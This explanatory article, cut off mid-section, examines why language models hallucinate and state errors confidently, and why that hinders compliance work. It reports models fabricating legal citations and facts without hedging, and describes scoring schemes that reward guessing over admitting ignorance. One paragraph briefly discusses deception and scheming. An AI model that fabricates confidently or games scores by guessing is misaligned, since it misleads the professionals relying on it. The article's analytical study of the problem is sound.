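# Hallucination and confident error in language models as a barrier to compliance work

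## What hallucination, confident error and compliance work mean

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models, and people use them to draft letters, summarise documents, write code and answer questions about law, money and health. The text usually reads well, but some of it is false, and the false parts are commonly called hallucinations. They are often only a nuisance, but they become a harder problem when a law or professional duty governs the text and somebody is accountable for it.

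In 2024, for example, a legal research tool, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, answered a question about bankruptcy by stating that a paragraph in the US Federal Rules of Bankruptcy Procedure makes deadlines "jurisdictional", meaning roughly that a court cannot excuse a party who misses one. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) reports that no such paragraph exists. The legal point was probably wrong too, since the Supreme Court had held that deadlines under a related provision are not jurisdictional.

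A bank's compliance officer might be about to sign a memo that relies on that answer to advise that the bank has lost its chance to contest a debt. The memo correctly names a rulebook she knows and states the claim without hedging. She would have to read the Rules to find the error.

Her memo contains a hallucination, which here means plausible model output that is false or unsupported by the source it relies on. It also contains a confident error, which is a wrong output worded with no sign of doubt, whatever its cause. The two usually occur together, and some definitions combine them. FINRA's *GenAI*, guidance from the body that oversees US brokerage firms, describes hallucinations as inaccurate or misleading information that "is presented as factual information". But either can occur without the other. A model can hedge a fabrication ("this may be the relevant case"), or confidently give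 last year's tax threshold as the current one because that figure was in its training text.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) give a small demonstration of both at once in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They asked three popular chatbots what "PGGB" stands for and got three different wrong expansions, including a closed-end fund and a "Perfect Guard Group Buy". None of the chatbots answered that it did not know.

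Citations can go wrong in two ways, and the difference matters a good deal to whoever checks them. In a reference failure, the cited case, paper, rule or software package does not exist, or the citation points to the wrong one. In a content failure, the source exists but does not contain what the output attributes to it. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, sorted errors from real US court filings into five types that mostly fall on one side or the other. One litigant cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", which corresponds to no case at all. An attorney cited a Pennsylvania decision under a database number that belongs to an unrelated case from New York. Those are reference failures. Altered quotations and misstated holdings are content failures, as when a lawyer cited *Blackwell v. Eskin*, a real decision, for a point about defamation pleadings that the opinion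 does not address. (A wrong page number sits somewhere in between. So, strictly, does the bankruptcy memo: the Rules are real and the paragraph is not. Treating the Rules as the cited source makes it a content failure.)

Searching a complete database will expose most reference failures, though confirming that a case doesn't exist can take time. A content failure passes that search, so someone has to read and understand the source and compare it with the claim. Magesh and colleagues therefore consider content failures potentially more dangerous than invented sources. They also found that vendors exploited the ambiguity over which kind of failure "hallucination" refers to. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, and the links did lead to real documents. But when asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, the company's tool linked to a real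 case that a different judge had written.

### Where the text comes from

In pretraining, the first stage of building a model, developers run an enormous body of text through it and adjust its internal numbers, called parameters, so that it gives high probability to the words that came next in the text. Kalai and colleagues liken the result to autocomplete. This process does not create a separate store of checked facts.

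In post-training, developers train the pretrained model further on examples of good answers and on scores from people or automatic graders, so that it follows instructions and makes fewer errors. The model can also learn to abstain at this stage, which means declining to answer or replying that it does not know.

Retrieval happens later, when somebody asks a question. The system searches a collection of documents and gives the model what it finds along with the question. Asked for the year of *Brown v. Board of Education*, a model without retrieval relies on what it learned in pretraining, while a model with retrieval can read the date in the case record. Magesh and colleagues compare the two to closed-book and open-book exams. Retrieval does not guarantee a right answer, and the bankruptcy example came from a system that used it.

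### Two definitions and three hard cases

Researchers do not agree on what counts as hallucination. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the term to work on machine translation around 2019, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source sentence. Summarisation researchers then applied it to any passage that the source document did not support, even if it was true. Once models were answering questions without a source document, many writers came to use the term to mean "factually wrong".

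There are two rival definitions of hallucination. Under the first, a hallucination is output that contradicts the facts. Under the second, it is output that the model's prompt or training data does not support. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defends the second definition and reserves the word "factuality" for agreement with the world. It argues that checking facts requires an outside arbiter, who may be hard to find or open to dispute, and that the two problems need different remedies, since abstention reduces unsupported output without making the model better informed. However, outsiders can rarely inspect the training data. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) accepts the second definition but calls checking output against training data difficult, and instead has models quote their sources.

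Under the fact-based definition, a true statement with an invented citation is not a hallucination if only the statement counts. That seems wrong, because the citation is also a claim, and a false one. Magesh and colleagues account for this problem with the label "misgrounded". Their example correctly states the constitutional right to same-sex marriage, as the law then stood, but attributes it to *Miranda v. Arizona*, an unrelated case, and they count the answer as hallucinated. Citing an invented case would be worse than citing a real but unrelated one. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), a survey of the field, goes further and counts a correct statement as a hallucination whenever nothing in the training data supports it, with or without a citation.

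Researchers disagree more sharply about whether a correct summary of an outdated rule is a hallucination. Bang and colleagues give the example of a model whose training data ends in September 2023 and which names Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics, when by the end of 2024 the right answer was Paris. They say the model has not hallucinated, since its answer matches its data. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025), however, lists "temporal disorientation" as a kind of hallucination. Magesh's group found a legal example in which a tool answered an abortion-law question with the "undue burden" standard, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022, and linked a real decision that described the old standard. They scored the answer as a hallucination, which is surely the more useful classification for anyone who has to act on current law.

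Definitions of hallucination differ on arithmetic mistakes, such as when a model adds four transfers listed in a prompt and gets the total wrong. Fan's group would call this faulty reasoning and not count it as hallucination. *HalluScore* (2026), another benchmark, also limits hallucination to unsupported real-world facts and calls every other wrong output an error. But *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) includes inconsistency with logical reasoning, as does Cossio. Under either definition, the wrong total is a confident error if the model states it without hedging.

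Liu, Gangal and colleagues think much of this disagreement comes from leaving the standard of comparison unstated. They ask evaluators to specify a reference world $W$ (a document, a database, the real world), what part of it the model can see, and a policy $P$ for settling conflicts between sources. Each claim $c$ that the model makes in response to an input $x$ then comes out true, false or unknown. An output $y$, with its set of claims $C(y)$, hallucinates exactly when

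$$\exists\, c \in C(y) \text{ such that } T_{W,P}(x,c) = \text{false}.$$

If a prompt says that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address, the reply is a hallucination when judged against the prompt, even though it is true.

For the memo, the reference world is the law in force on the day of signature together with the facts in the file, and the conflict policy puts the official text above everything else. By that standard, the invented citation, the superseded rule presented as current and the wrong total are all false. A claim that nobody can confirm or refute gets the value "unknown", which the formula does not count as a hallucination, but no careful officer would sign a memo containing one. The definition above therefore includes the words "or unsupported".

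### Neighbouring kinds of error

The term "hallucination" describes a defect in the output, while some of the terms that people confuse with it describe where the process went wrong. In a retrieval error, the search step fetches the wrong document, such as another state's version of a rule, and the model may then summarise it perfectly. In a reasoning error, the facts are right but the model makes a mistake in reasoning from them, as with the four transfers. These distinctions matter mostly for choosing a fix, since a better search index won't correct an addition error. A published hallucination rate may include or exclude such errors, depending on the definition used.

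*Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) defines deception by a model as a deliberate attempt to create or maintain a belief that the model considers false. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) similarly reserves "lying" for cases where the model has the true answer available but an instruction or some other goal pushes it towards a false one. A model that fabricates a citation because no better continuation was available meets neither definition. Still, the distinction is less clear than these definitions suggest. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) places fabricated citations and strategic deception in a single framework, and Liu and Gangal's group describe an intermediate case in which training rewards a confident-sounding answer even where the model's internal state registers uncertainty. The officer reading the memo cannot tell from the text alone which of these occurred, because the sentence is equally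 fluent in every case.

### What makes work compliance work

Work counts as compliance work if its output must satisfy a law, standard or professional duty, a named person or firm is answerable for meeting that requirement, and the work leaves a record that someone else can inspect afterwards.

When a bank's marketing team uses a language model to draft copy for a new savings app, an editor can delete a silly suggestion, and nobody will ask about the wording years later. An error is more serious in a suspicious-activity report, the filing by which a bank tells the authorities that it suspects money laundering or another crime. The law determines when the bank must file and what the report has to cover. The bank is responsible for the report, and examiners can later compare its narrative with the account records. An invented transfer in that narrative could lead investigators to pursue an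 innocent customer.

Whether work counts as compliance work depends on the task, not the industry or department. The savings copy becomes compliance work once it states an interest rate, because advertising rules then apply to it. The person or organisation answerable for the work doesn't have to be a regulated professional. For example, Deloitte partly refunded the Australian government for a report containing errors that AI had allegedly generated.

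Accuracy is only one of the barriers that people in such jobs name, and perhaps not the largest. For *Towards Human-Centered RegTech*, Hu, Yao and Lu (2025) interviewed 24 experienced professionals, recruited in mid-2024 from law, healthcare, technology and other fields. Their foremost worry was leaking confidential information. Participants also raised concerns about intellectual property, and they saw inaccurate output as a direct threat of professional liability. Several treated every output as an unverified draft. One analyst said, "This isn't improving efficiency; it's just adding to my 'auditing' workload."

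A much larger survey found similar concern about privacy but the opposite result on efficiency. In *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?*, Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues (2026) questioned 3,362 public-sector workers in ten countries in March 2025. More than 70% were concerned about security and privacy, and more than half said there was too little guidance. Among those who used generative AI, 45% worried about accuracy, but around 80% said it had made them more productive. The respondents came from an online panel that probably over-represents people comfortable with technology, and they mostly used the tools for emails and documents, so their answers don't show whether the same gains occur in work that needs a signature. The results still make it hard to assume that checking cancels out the productivity gain in every kind of work.

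### The argument

The case that hallucination and confident error block compliance work, and do more than irritate the people who do it, runs as follows:

1. Models err at a rate that matters.
2. The errors carry no mark that would let a reader pick them out.
3. The rules require someone to check the output.
4. Checking costs most of the time or money that the model saved.

Therefore the net gain from using a model in compliance-oriented work is small or negative.

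Nearly all of this appears in the work of one legal scholar. Yuvaraj (2025), in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, argues that any gain in efficiency brings a correspondingly greater need to verify by hand, so AI's net value to lawyers is "often negligible". In a newspaper commentary, *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025), he explains that lawyers must verify their work exhaustively because the tools make mistakes, users cannot see how the tools reached an answer, and lawyers must stand by everything they produce. He offers the conclusion as a hypothesis.

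Suppose a compliance officer receives a memo with a hundred citations, some of them false. If the false ones were marked, she would open only those. Without marks, she has to open all hundred, which takes about as long whether ten are false or one is. Lower error rates therefore save her some correction but very little checking, unless they fall far enough to change what the rules require of her or what a prudent person would check.

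*From Process to Evidence* (2026) points out that a lawyer without test results for her tool on her kind of task must either verify everything or accept significant risk. With such results, she might reasonably check less, and at least one professional opinion already allows this.

The step from the fourth premise to the conclusion also needs care. Net gain is the saving minus the time spent on checking and correction and the expected harm from residual errors, which the check misses. If a model saves ten hours of drafting and checking takes eight, the officer is still two hours ahead. The result turns negative only if corrections and residual errors outweigh those two hours, which a single sanction or fine could easily do.

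The size of these quantities has to be measured. Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a commentary in a Canadian legal magazine, reasonably objects that Yuvaraj's paradox rests on no new empirical evidence. It adds that law firms adopt these tools for gains on particular parts of their files, so a poor result in legal research would not rule out their other uses. The fourth premise may well hold for a bankruptcy memo but not for meeting minutes in the same file.

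## Why training and grading produce false statements

Kalai and colleagues, whose *Nature* paper supplied the "PGGB" example, prove that a model that learns to imitate text will produce some false statements even if every sentence it learned from is true. Developers therefore can't eliminate hallucinations just by cleaning the training text, which supports the first premise, that models err at a rate that matters. Later training could remove these false statements, but in the paper's account it leaves many in place because the tests developers use to compare models reward guessing over admitting ignorance.

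In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for the birthday of the first author, Adam Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai was born in autumn.

### Sorting statements and producing them

The proof compares producing statements, which is what a language model does, with sorting statements into valid and false, a task called "Is it valid?" (IIV). Half of the statements to be sorted come from the training text, which the proof assumes to be free of errors, and the other half are false statements picked at random.

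Any language model can be used to sort valid statements from false ones, even though nobody trained it to. A model assigns every possible text a probability, which is the product of the probabilities it gives to each successive word. The sorter accepts a statement as valid if its probability is above a fixed cut-off and rejects it otherwise. The proof sets the cut-off at one divided by the number of possible false statements. A birthday has 364 possible wrong dates, so the sorter accepts any date that the model gives a probability above 1/364.

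The theorem puts a floor under the model's error rate:

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\cdot\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} \;-\; \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} \;-\; \delta$$

- $\text{err}$ is the probability that a text the model generates is false.
- $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of the pile that the model, used as a sorter, puts on the wrong side.
- $\mathcal{V}$ is the set of valid texts and $\mathcal{E}$ the set of plausible but false ones. The bars stand for the number of texts in each.
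- $\delta$ is the gap between two totals: the probability that the model gives to all the texts its sorter accepts, and the probability of those same texts in the training data.

In the birthday example, each person has two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong dates, so $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ is 2/364, or about 0.005. If the sorter misfiles 10% of the pile, the bound is 2 × 0.10 − 0.005, or about 0.19, minus $\delta$. If $\delta$ is close to zero, at least about 19% of the model's responses will be wrong.

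The factor of two comes from how the pile is made up. A false statement has a weight of only $1/(2|\mathcal{E}|)$ in the pile, but the sorter accepts it only if the model generates it with a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, which is more than twice that weight. If the sorter rejects true statements from the training text, a model with a small $\delta$ still has to give the rejected texts, taken together, about as much probability as they have in the training text. There are few true ones and each gets at most $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, so they account for very little of that probability, and the rest goes to false statements.

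The bound implies errors only when $\delta$ is small, and pretraining pushes $\delta$ towards zero. If a model gave too much total probability to the texts above the cut-off, scaling all their probabilities down would improve its predictions of the training text, and training makes that kind of adjustment. A small $\delta$ is a weak form of calibration. (The next section covers how well a finished model's confidence matches its accuracy, which is a separate matter.) A model that answers "I don't know" to everything never errs, which the bound allows because its $\delta$ is large. But such a model predicts text very badly, so pretraining would not produce it.

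In a short talk on the work, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala condenses the theorem to "if you can't distinguish valid from invalid, you will hallucinate". He adds that this can't be quite right, because a model that always abstains would not hallucinate. The bound also covers both rival definitions of hallucination, output that contradicts the facts and output that lacks support in the training data. Kalai and colleagues point out that if the training text contains only truths, a false output meets both definitions.

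Abbott, in *"Why language models hallucinate"— according to OpenAI*, a critical blog post, argues that hallucination doesn't need this much explanation, because developers train language models to produce fluent language and nobody should expect them to tell true statements from false ones. This describes pretraining fairly, but it doesn't explain why models make some kinds of errors and not others. Models rarely misspell words, for example, even though nobody labels correct spelling or true statements in the training text. The theorem explains the difference, because spelling follows rules that a sorter can learn and birthdays do not.

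### Facts that appear only once

Some sorting errors come from a poor model, and a better model can fix them. In the 2025 tests, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in ten trials, although there is only one. Models receive text in chunks, such as D/EEP/SEE/K, rather than letter by letter, which makes letters harder to count. A related model, DeepSeek-R1, writes out intermediate steps before answering. It spelled out the word and counted correctly.

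A model cannot work out a birthday that was missing from its training data. For arbitrary facts like this, Kalai and colleagues derive a more specific lower bound on the hallucination rate from the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts.

The model might remember perfectly every fact it saw only once. The share of once-seen facts matters because it estimates how much the model has never seen, by a method that goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good. If a fifth of the butterflies in a naturalist's net belong to species she has caught only once, she can expect about a fifth of her future catches to be new species. In the same way, many once-seen birthdays in the training text imply many birthdays that the text left out, and the model's errors fall on those. Kalai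 and colleagues prove this in the supplement to the *Nature* paper. Because the training process had no access to the missing answers, they treat those answers as if they were picked at random after training finished, so no model can do better than chance at guessing them.

The full statement holds with at least 99% probability:

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \delta - \frac{2}{m} - s(N), \qquad s(N) = \frac{6\ln N + 35}{\sqrt{N}}$$

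Here $\text{sr}$ is the number of questions that the training data answers exactly once, divided by the number $N$ of training examples, and $m$ is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has (364 for birthdays). The last term, $s(N)$, corrects for sample size and can lower the floor substantially. With 100 million examples it is about 0.015, so an $\text{sr}$ of 0.20 gives a floor of about 0.18 minus $\delta$. With one million examples, the floor is about 0.08 minus $\delta$. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gave an earlier version of the bound that left out prompts and the option of abstaining. The new version includes both, and it shows that adding many "I don't know" responses to the training text would not solve the problem.

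Models rarely get national capitals wrong because the training text repeats them so often. It also repeats the best-known statutes and cases. But much of what a compliance officer looks up, such as one state's late-filing fee or the date a minor amendment took effect, may appear on one official page and hardly anywhere else. A reader can't deduce these details from the rest of the law, just as they can't deduce a person's birthday from other facts about them. Rules are less random than birthdays, though. Many deadlines are 30 days, so a model that guesses 30 will often be right, but when it is wrong, the answer will still look normal.

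The theory explains invented citations less well. Publications tend to be mentioned in many places, such as reference lists and authors' web pages, so few of them should be facts that appear only once in the training data. Yet false references are a notorious kind of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause is a poor model, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. If so, a model can still give the wrong volume number for a much-cited case. A database lookup can at least fix that kind of error, whereas a model cannot work out a fee that was not in its training data.

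*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) tested the relationship by controlling how often facts appear in the training data. Miao and Kearns first trained very simple models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 statements about films. As the share of facts that appeared only once rose from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0 to about 50%. The rate did not reach 100%, which is consistent with the bound because miscalibration also rose. They then trained four small language models on invented biographies and again found fewer hallucinations when fewer facts appeared only once.

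They also deliberately made the models worse calibrated by repeating a small part of the training data, which concentrates probability on facts the model has learned well. In one model, repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training cut hallucination by roughly 40%. In two others, late repetition increased hallucination, and only early repetition reduced it, by 8 to 10%. All of these models are tiny by current standards, and the two reviewers of the published paper were Kalai and Vempala themselves. The experiments support the direction of the effect but don't provide a reliable estimate of hallucination rates in today's systems.

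### Why later training leaves the guesses in

Some post-training methods demonstrably reduce hallucination in pretrained models. Kalai and colleagues argue that the problem persists because of how developers measure success. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining.

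OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, gives the example of a model that doesn't know someone's birthday and guesses 10 September. The guess has a 1-in-365 chance of being right. Over 1,000 such questions, a model that guesses would get about three right and make about 997 false statements. If only right answers earned points, it would still score higher than a model that abstained every time.

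The *Nature* paper examines ten influential tests and finds that nine give no credit for admitting ignorance. One of the nine is SWE-bench, a software repair test in which a wrong repair scores the same as an admission of uncertainty. The exception, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which an answer that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4, while a fair answer containing hallucinations can get 5 or 6. Developers use such scores to choose training data and algorithms, and to decide which version of a model to keep. A few specialised hallucination tests have made little difference because a model that does well on them by abstaining will lose points on nearly all the others.

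Results from two OpenAI models show how guessing can raise both accuracy and errors. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and almost never abstained. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy alone. When the researchers told both models that errors carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini guessed too. Its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's, but its error rate rose to 76.7%, an increase of almost ten false answers for each extra right one.

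It is less certain how far this incentive explains what developers do. The paper shows that the common tests reward guessing, but it does not trace any company's decision to reject a safer model because of its score. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it scores lower on accuracy than its predecessor, which abstains far less. Competition on test scores is probably one of several influences on developers. Users may also dislike being told that a model doesn't know, which would put pressure on developers even if every test stopped rewarding guesses.

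### How sure a model should be before it answers

The obvious repair is to penalise errors. Let a right answer score 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L. If the model has a probability p of being right, the expected score for answering is

$$p - (1-p)L.$$

This is greater than zero, the score for abstaining, exactly when

$$p > \frac{L}{1+L} = t.$$

The value t is the correctness threshold. An equivalent scheme gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and t for abstaining. The table shows the threshold for several penalties, and the expected score under each for an answer that is 95% likely to be right.

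| Penalty L | Threshold t | Expected score of a 95%-sure answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 99 | 0.99 | −4.00 |

A penalty of 99 is not far-fetched in compliance work. Suppose a correct answer saves the officer ten minutes of research. If a wrong one that slips into a filing costs her firm sixteen and a half hours of corrections and correspondence with the regulator, L is already 99, before counting any fine. She should then want the model to abstain unless it is more than 99% likely to be right. An answer that is 95% likely to be right, which would be excellent in most conversations, is worth a good deal less to her than silence. (The calculation assumes that she relies on the answer without checking it. Checking lowers the penalty, but it takes time of its own.)

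Developers can't build her threshold into the model because they don't know what she will use the answer for. Even within one memo the stakes vary, since a wrong filing deadline is far worse than a wrong date in a background paragraph. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose "open rubrics", which state the scoring rule in the question. A model could then guess freely when the rule has no penalty for errors and abstain more often when the penalty is high. They want developers to rewrite the main tests this way so that models no longer lose points for abstaining when they should.

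### What happened when models knew the rules

The researchers tested the proposal on SimpleQA in February 2026 with four models that were then at the frontier. In the first condition, each model answered the question once. In the second, the model answered twice and then judged whether its answers agreed. If they did, the first answer stood. If they didn't, the model abstained. The idea is that a model making up an answer will often make up a different one the next time, as DeepSeek-V3 did with Kalai's birthday.

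The results without any stated scoring rule are below. Each share of wrong answers is the published accuracy minus the published score at a penalty of 1.

| Model | Right, no check | Wrong, no check | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

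The check removed a third of Claude's errors and about two-thirds of the other models' errors. Every model also lost some right answers, so a developer who looks only at accuracy would reject the check even though it reduces errors.

The conflict disappeared when the rule was stated in the question. At a penalty of 1, the check raised Gemini's score from 0.46 to 0.55 and GPT-5's from 0.18 to 0.30, with smaller gains for the other two models. At a penalty of zero, the researchers changed the procedure so that the model picked the better of its two answers and never abstained, which raised accuracy slightly for all four models. A developer would therefore have a reason to adopt the technique under either rule.

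The results at higher penalties are more worrying for compliance work. At L = 3 and L = 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, which means that a program answering "I don't know" to every question would have beaten them. A negative score has a simple meaning. If a model gets a share a of the questions right and a share e wrong, its score is a − Le, and this is negative exactly when

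$$\frac{a}{a+e} < \frac{L}{1+L} = t.$$

Under the instructions, answering made sense only if a model was more than 90% likely to be right, but fewer than 90% of the answers the models gave were right. They abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not nearly enough.

The experiment did not test L = 99. A model that misses a 75% target seems unlikely to hit a 99% one, so an officer cannot get the reliability she needs just by adding "answer only if you are certain" to her question. On the other hand, SimpleQA consists of obscure trivia, such as the years a particular man was vice president of Mexico. A model might judge its own knowledge better on a familiar body of regulation, and the experiment used default settings without tuning. Newer models have also replaced these four, and a later section covers their performance.

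Retrieval would help with trivia and obscure rules. But *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) notes that right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess when a search fails to turn up a clear answer.

### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Several papers aim to prove that every language model must hallucinate. A common method is diagonalisation, a technique from mathematical logic. The proof numbers all possible models and all questions, then imagines a world in which the right answer to each question differs from the answer given by the model with the same number. Every model is then wrong about at least one question in that world. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) extends this type of argument so that each model is wrong on infinitely many questions, and concludes that neither a different architecture nor better training could avoid the result.

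Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, agrees that hallucination is inevitable but rejects the proof in the form that another group published in 2024. The mathematics is sound, but the assumptions are odd. If the facts are constructed specifically to contradict a model, its errors reveal little about models. Real questions and answers also have a limited length, so there are only finitely many of them, and it is strange to count "I don't know" as a wrong answer. Xu also describes a reply by Suzuki and colleagues, who argue that good enough data and training could make hallucination arbitrarily rare, even if infinitely many questions trigger it.

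The *Nature* paper denies that hallucination is inevitable. Its bound applies to pretrained models with a small $\delta$, and a finished product need not be one. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives the counterexample of a program that never hallucinates because it answers only what its question-and-answer database and calculator cover, and otherwise outputs "I don't know". Vempala sees no reason in principle why post-training could not reduce the hallucination rate to zero. Recognizing when to decline a question does not require a large model either. OpenAI gives the example of a small model with no knowledge of Māori, which can decline any question in the language, whereas a model with a little Māori has to estimate how reliable its answer is.

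Critics answer that such a program is of little use. Xu argues that a system that has learned that 1 + 1 = 2, and that doubling a number means adding it to itself, should be able to work out 1 × 2, and that a system that declined every question outside its records would be a database. Any system that goes beyond its records will sometimes be wrong, because the past is an imperfect guide to new cases. Xu adds that a second model trained to catch the errors has the same weakness, because it will also meet cases unlike those it learned from.

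Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, makes the trade-off between error and abstention precise for programs that answer yes-or-no questions about mathematics and may abstain. Imamura applies a classical result to show that a program that never gives a wrong answer cannot say yes to every statement that follows from the axioms of a standard theory of arithmetic and no to every statement that contradicts them. It must abstain on some questions that have a definite answer. This is a worst case, and it does not arise in simpler theories, such as arithmetic with addition alone. Imamura says explicitly that the result has no bearing on how often real models err.

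Abstention may also limit scientific discovery. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) start from the same once-seen facts and point out that new discoveries, like hallucinations, are statements absent from the training data, so a model that stopped guessing would also stop making discoveries. They consider plausible conjectures that the data neither establishes nor rules out. If a share γ of the conjectures a model makes are true, it makes γ/(1−γ) discoveries per hallucination, or one when γ = 0.5. In their experiments with materials and DNA sequences, training data with more once-seen facts led to more discoveries.

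A compliance officer needs the rule as it stands and has no use for bold conjectures or the discoveries they might lead to. For her, the reply to the impossibility arguments is largely right, because a tool that covers a limited set of rules and declines everything else is possible and would be valuable. The critics' point still applies in a milder form, since she must do the research herself whenever the tool abstains. A model that abstains often may also still answer the wrong questions. GPT-5-mini declined 63% of SimpleQA, and more than half of the answers it did give were wrong. To abstain usefully, a model needs some internal signal of what it knows.

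### How a model comes to answer or abstain

There is good evidence that such signals exist. Interpretability researchers can measure which parts of a model become active when it is asked a question, then alter those parts to see what changes. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies that found circuits for recognising named people and things and traced some hallucinations to misfires in those circuits. A little-known statute whose title resembles that of a famous one might cause such a misfire, though this is only a guess.

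Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, looked for a signal of missing knowledge in Qwen3-4B, a small open model. They wrote pairs of questions that differed only in whether the thing they named was real, such as who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and who wrote *Starlight Reverie*, a novel that doesn't exist. From 64 pairs, they computed the average difference in the model's internal activity between the two versions. Adding this difference back in while the model processed a question made it abstain more often, and subtracting it had the opposite effect, so the pattern helps control whether the model abstains. But adding it also made the model decline some questions it should have answered.

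Nguyen and colleagues investigated why models still answer if they have the signal, using ten open models from five families. They tested the models on questions with no definite answer, reading passages that lacked the necessary information, and multi-step problems with a supporting document removed. Just before a model writes its first word, it assigns a score to every possible opening. The researchers calculated a margin by subtracting the score of the most likely opening for an abstention from the score of the most likely opening for an answer. A positive margin means that the model leans towards answering, and the sign of the margin matched what the model did in 97.6% of cases.

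The margin was generally lower for unanswerable questions, so the models distinguished them to some extent. But it was still positive for 27% of those questions, ranging from 11% in the best model to 41% in the worst. The group then attached an adjustable gate to each model component to find out which ones affected the decision. In the typical model, only about 5% did. Components that favour answering tended to act early and build up a lead, while those that favour abstaining acted later and were often too weak to reverse it.

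Tenfold amplification of the components that favour answering almost eliminated unnecessary abstentions, but amplifying those that favour abstaining had little effect on unsupported answers, even at a factor of a thousand. A small separate program that read the activity of these components chose correctly between answering and abstaining 12.2 percentage points more often than the model's own margin did. Some hallucination therefore looks like a failure to act on information the model already has, so developers could reduce it without teaching the model new facts.

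The models in the main experiments were small, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The margin correctly ranked pairs of one answerable and one unanswerable question about 81% of the time on average, far short of what a 99% threshold demands. The unanswerable questions were also unanswerable by design. The more dangerous case for the officer is an answerable question whose answer the model learned wrongly, or learned correctly before the law changed. If last year's tax threshold appeared hundreds of times in the training text, the model may have no internal sign of doubt to amplify.

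## What a confident tone tells the reader

Nguyen and colleagues measured signals inside the model, but the compliance officer has only the finished memo. The argument's second premise is that nothing in the text lets her pick out the errors. Testing this premise requires separating three things that people call confidence.

Suppose a model writes "The late-filing fee is $250." When it generated the figure, it gave "250" a probability of, say, 0.6, and "200" and "500" shared most of the rest. This is the token probability (a token is a word or part of a word), and an ordinary chat window doesn't display it. If a compliance officer asks how sure the model is, it may reply "95%". This stated confidence is new text and need not match the 0.6. The sentence about the fee also has a tone, which is flat and unhedged.

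Most readers can judge a claim only by its tone, which depends on much besides the model's knowledge. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) examined five commercial models and found that the conversation and the subject area strongly influenced how often they hedged. A "may" in a compliance memo could therefore reflect the topic more than any weakness in the claim.

### Measuring calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct. For example, 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence should be right. If only 70% are right, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

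Researchers mostly use two measures. For expected calibration error (ECE), they sort answers into bands by confidence and average the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each band by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\bigr|$$

The Brier score is the average squared distance between the confidence $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

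$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} (p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower values are better for both measures. In the example, the ECE is 0.20 and the Brier score is (70 × 0.1² + 30 × 0.9²)/100, which equals 0.25. The table compares this model with two others that also get 70 of 100 answers right.

| Confidence | Right answers | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on all 100 | 70 of 100 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
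| 70% on all 100 | 70 of 100 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 96% on 50, 44% on the other 50 | 48 of 50, 22 of 50 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.81 |

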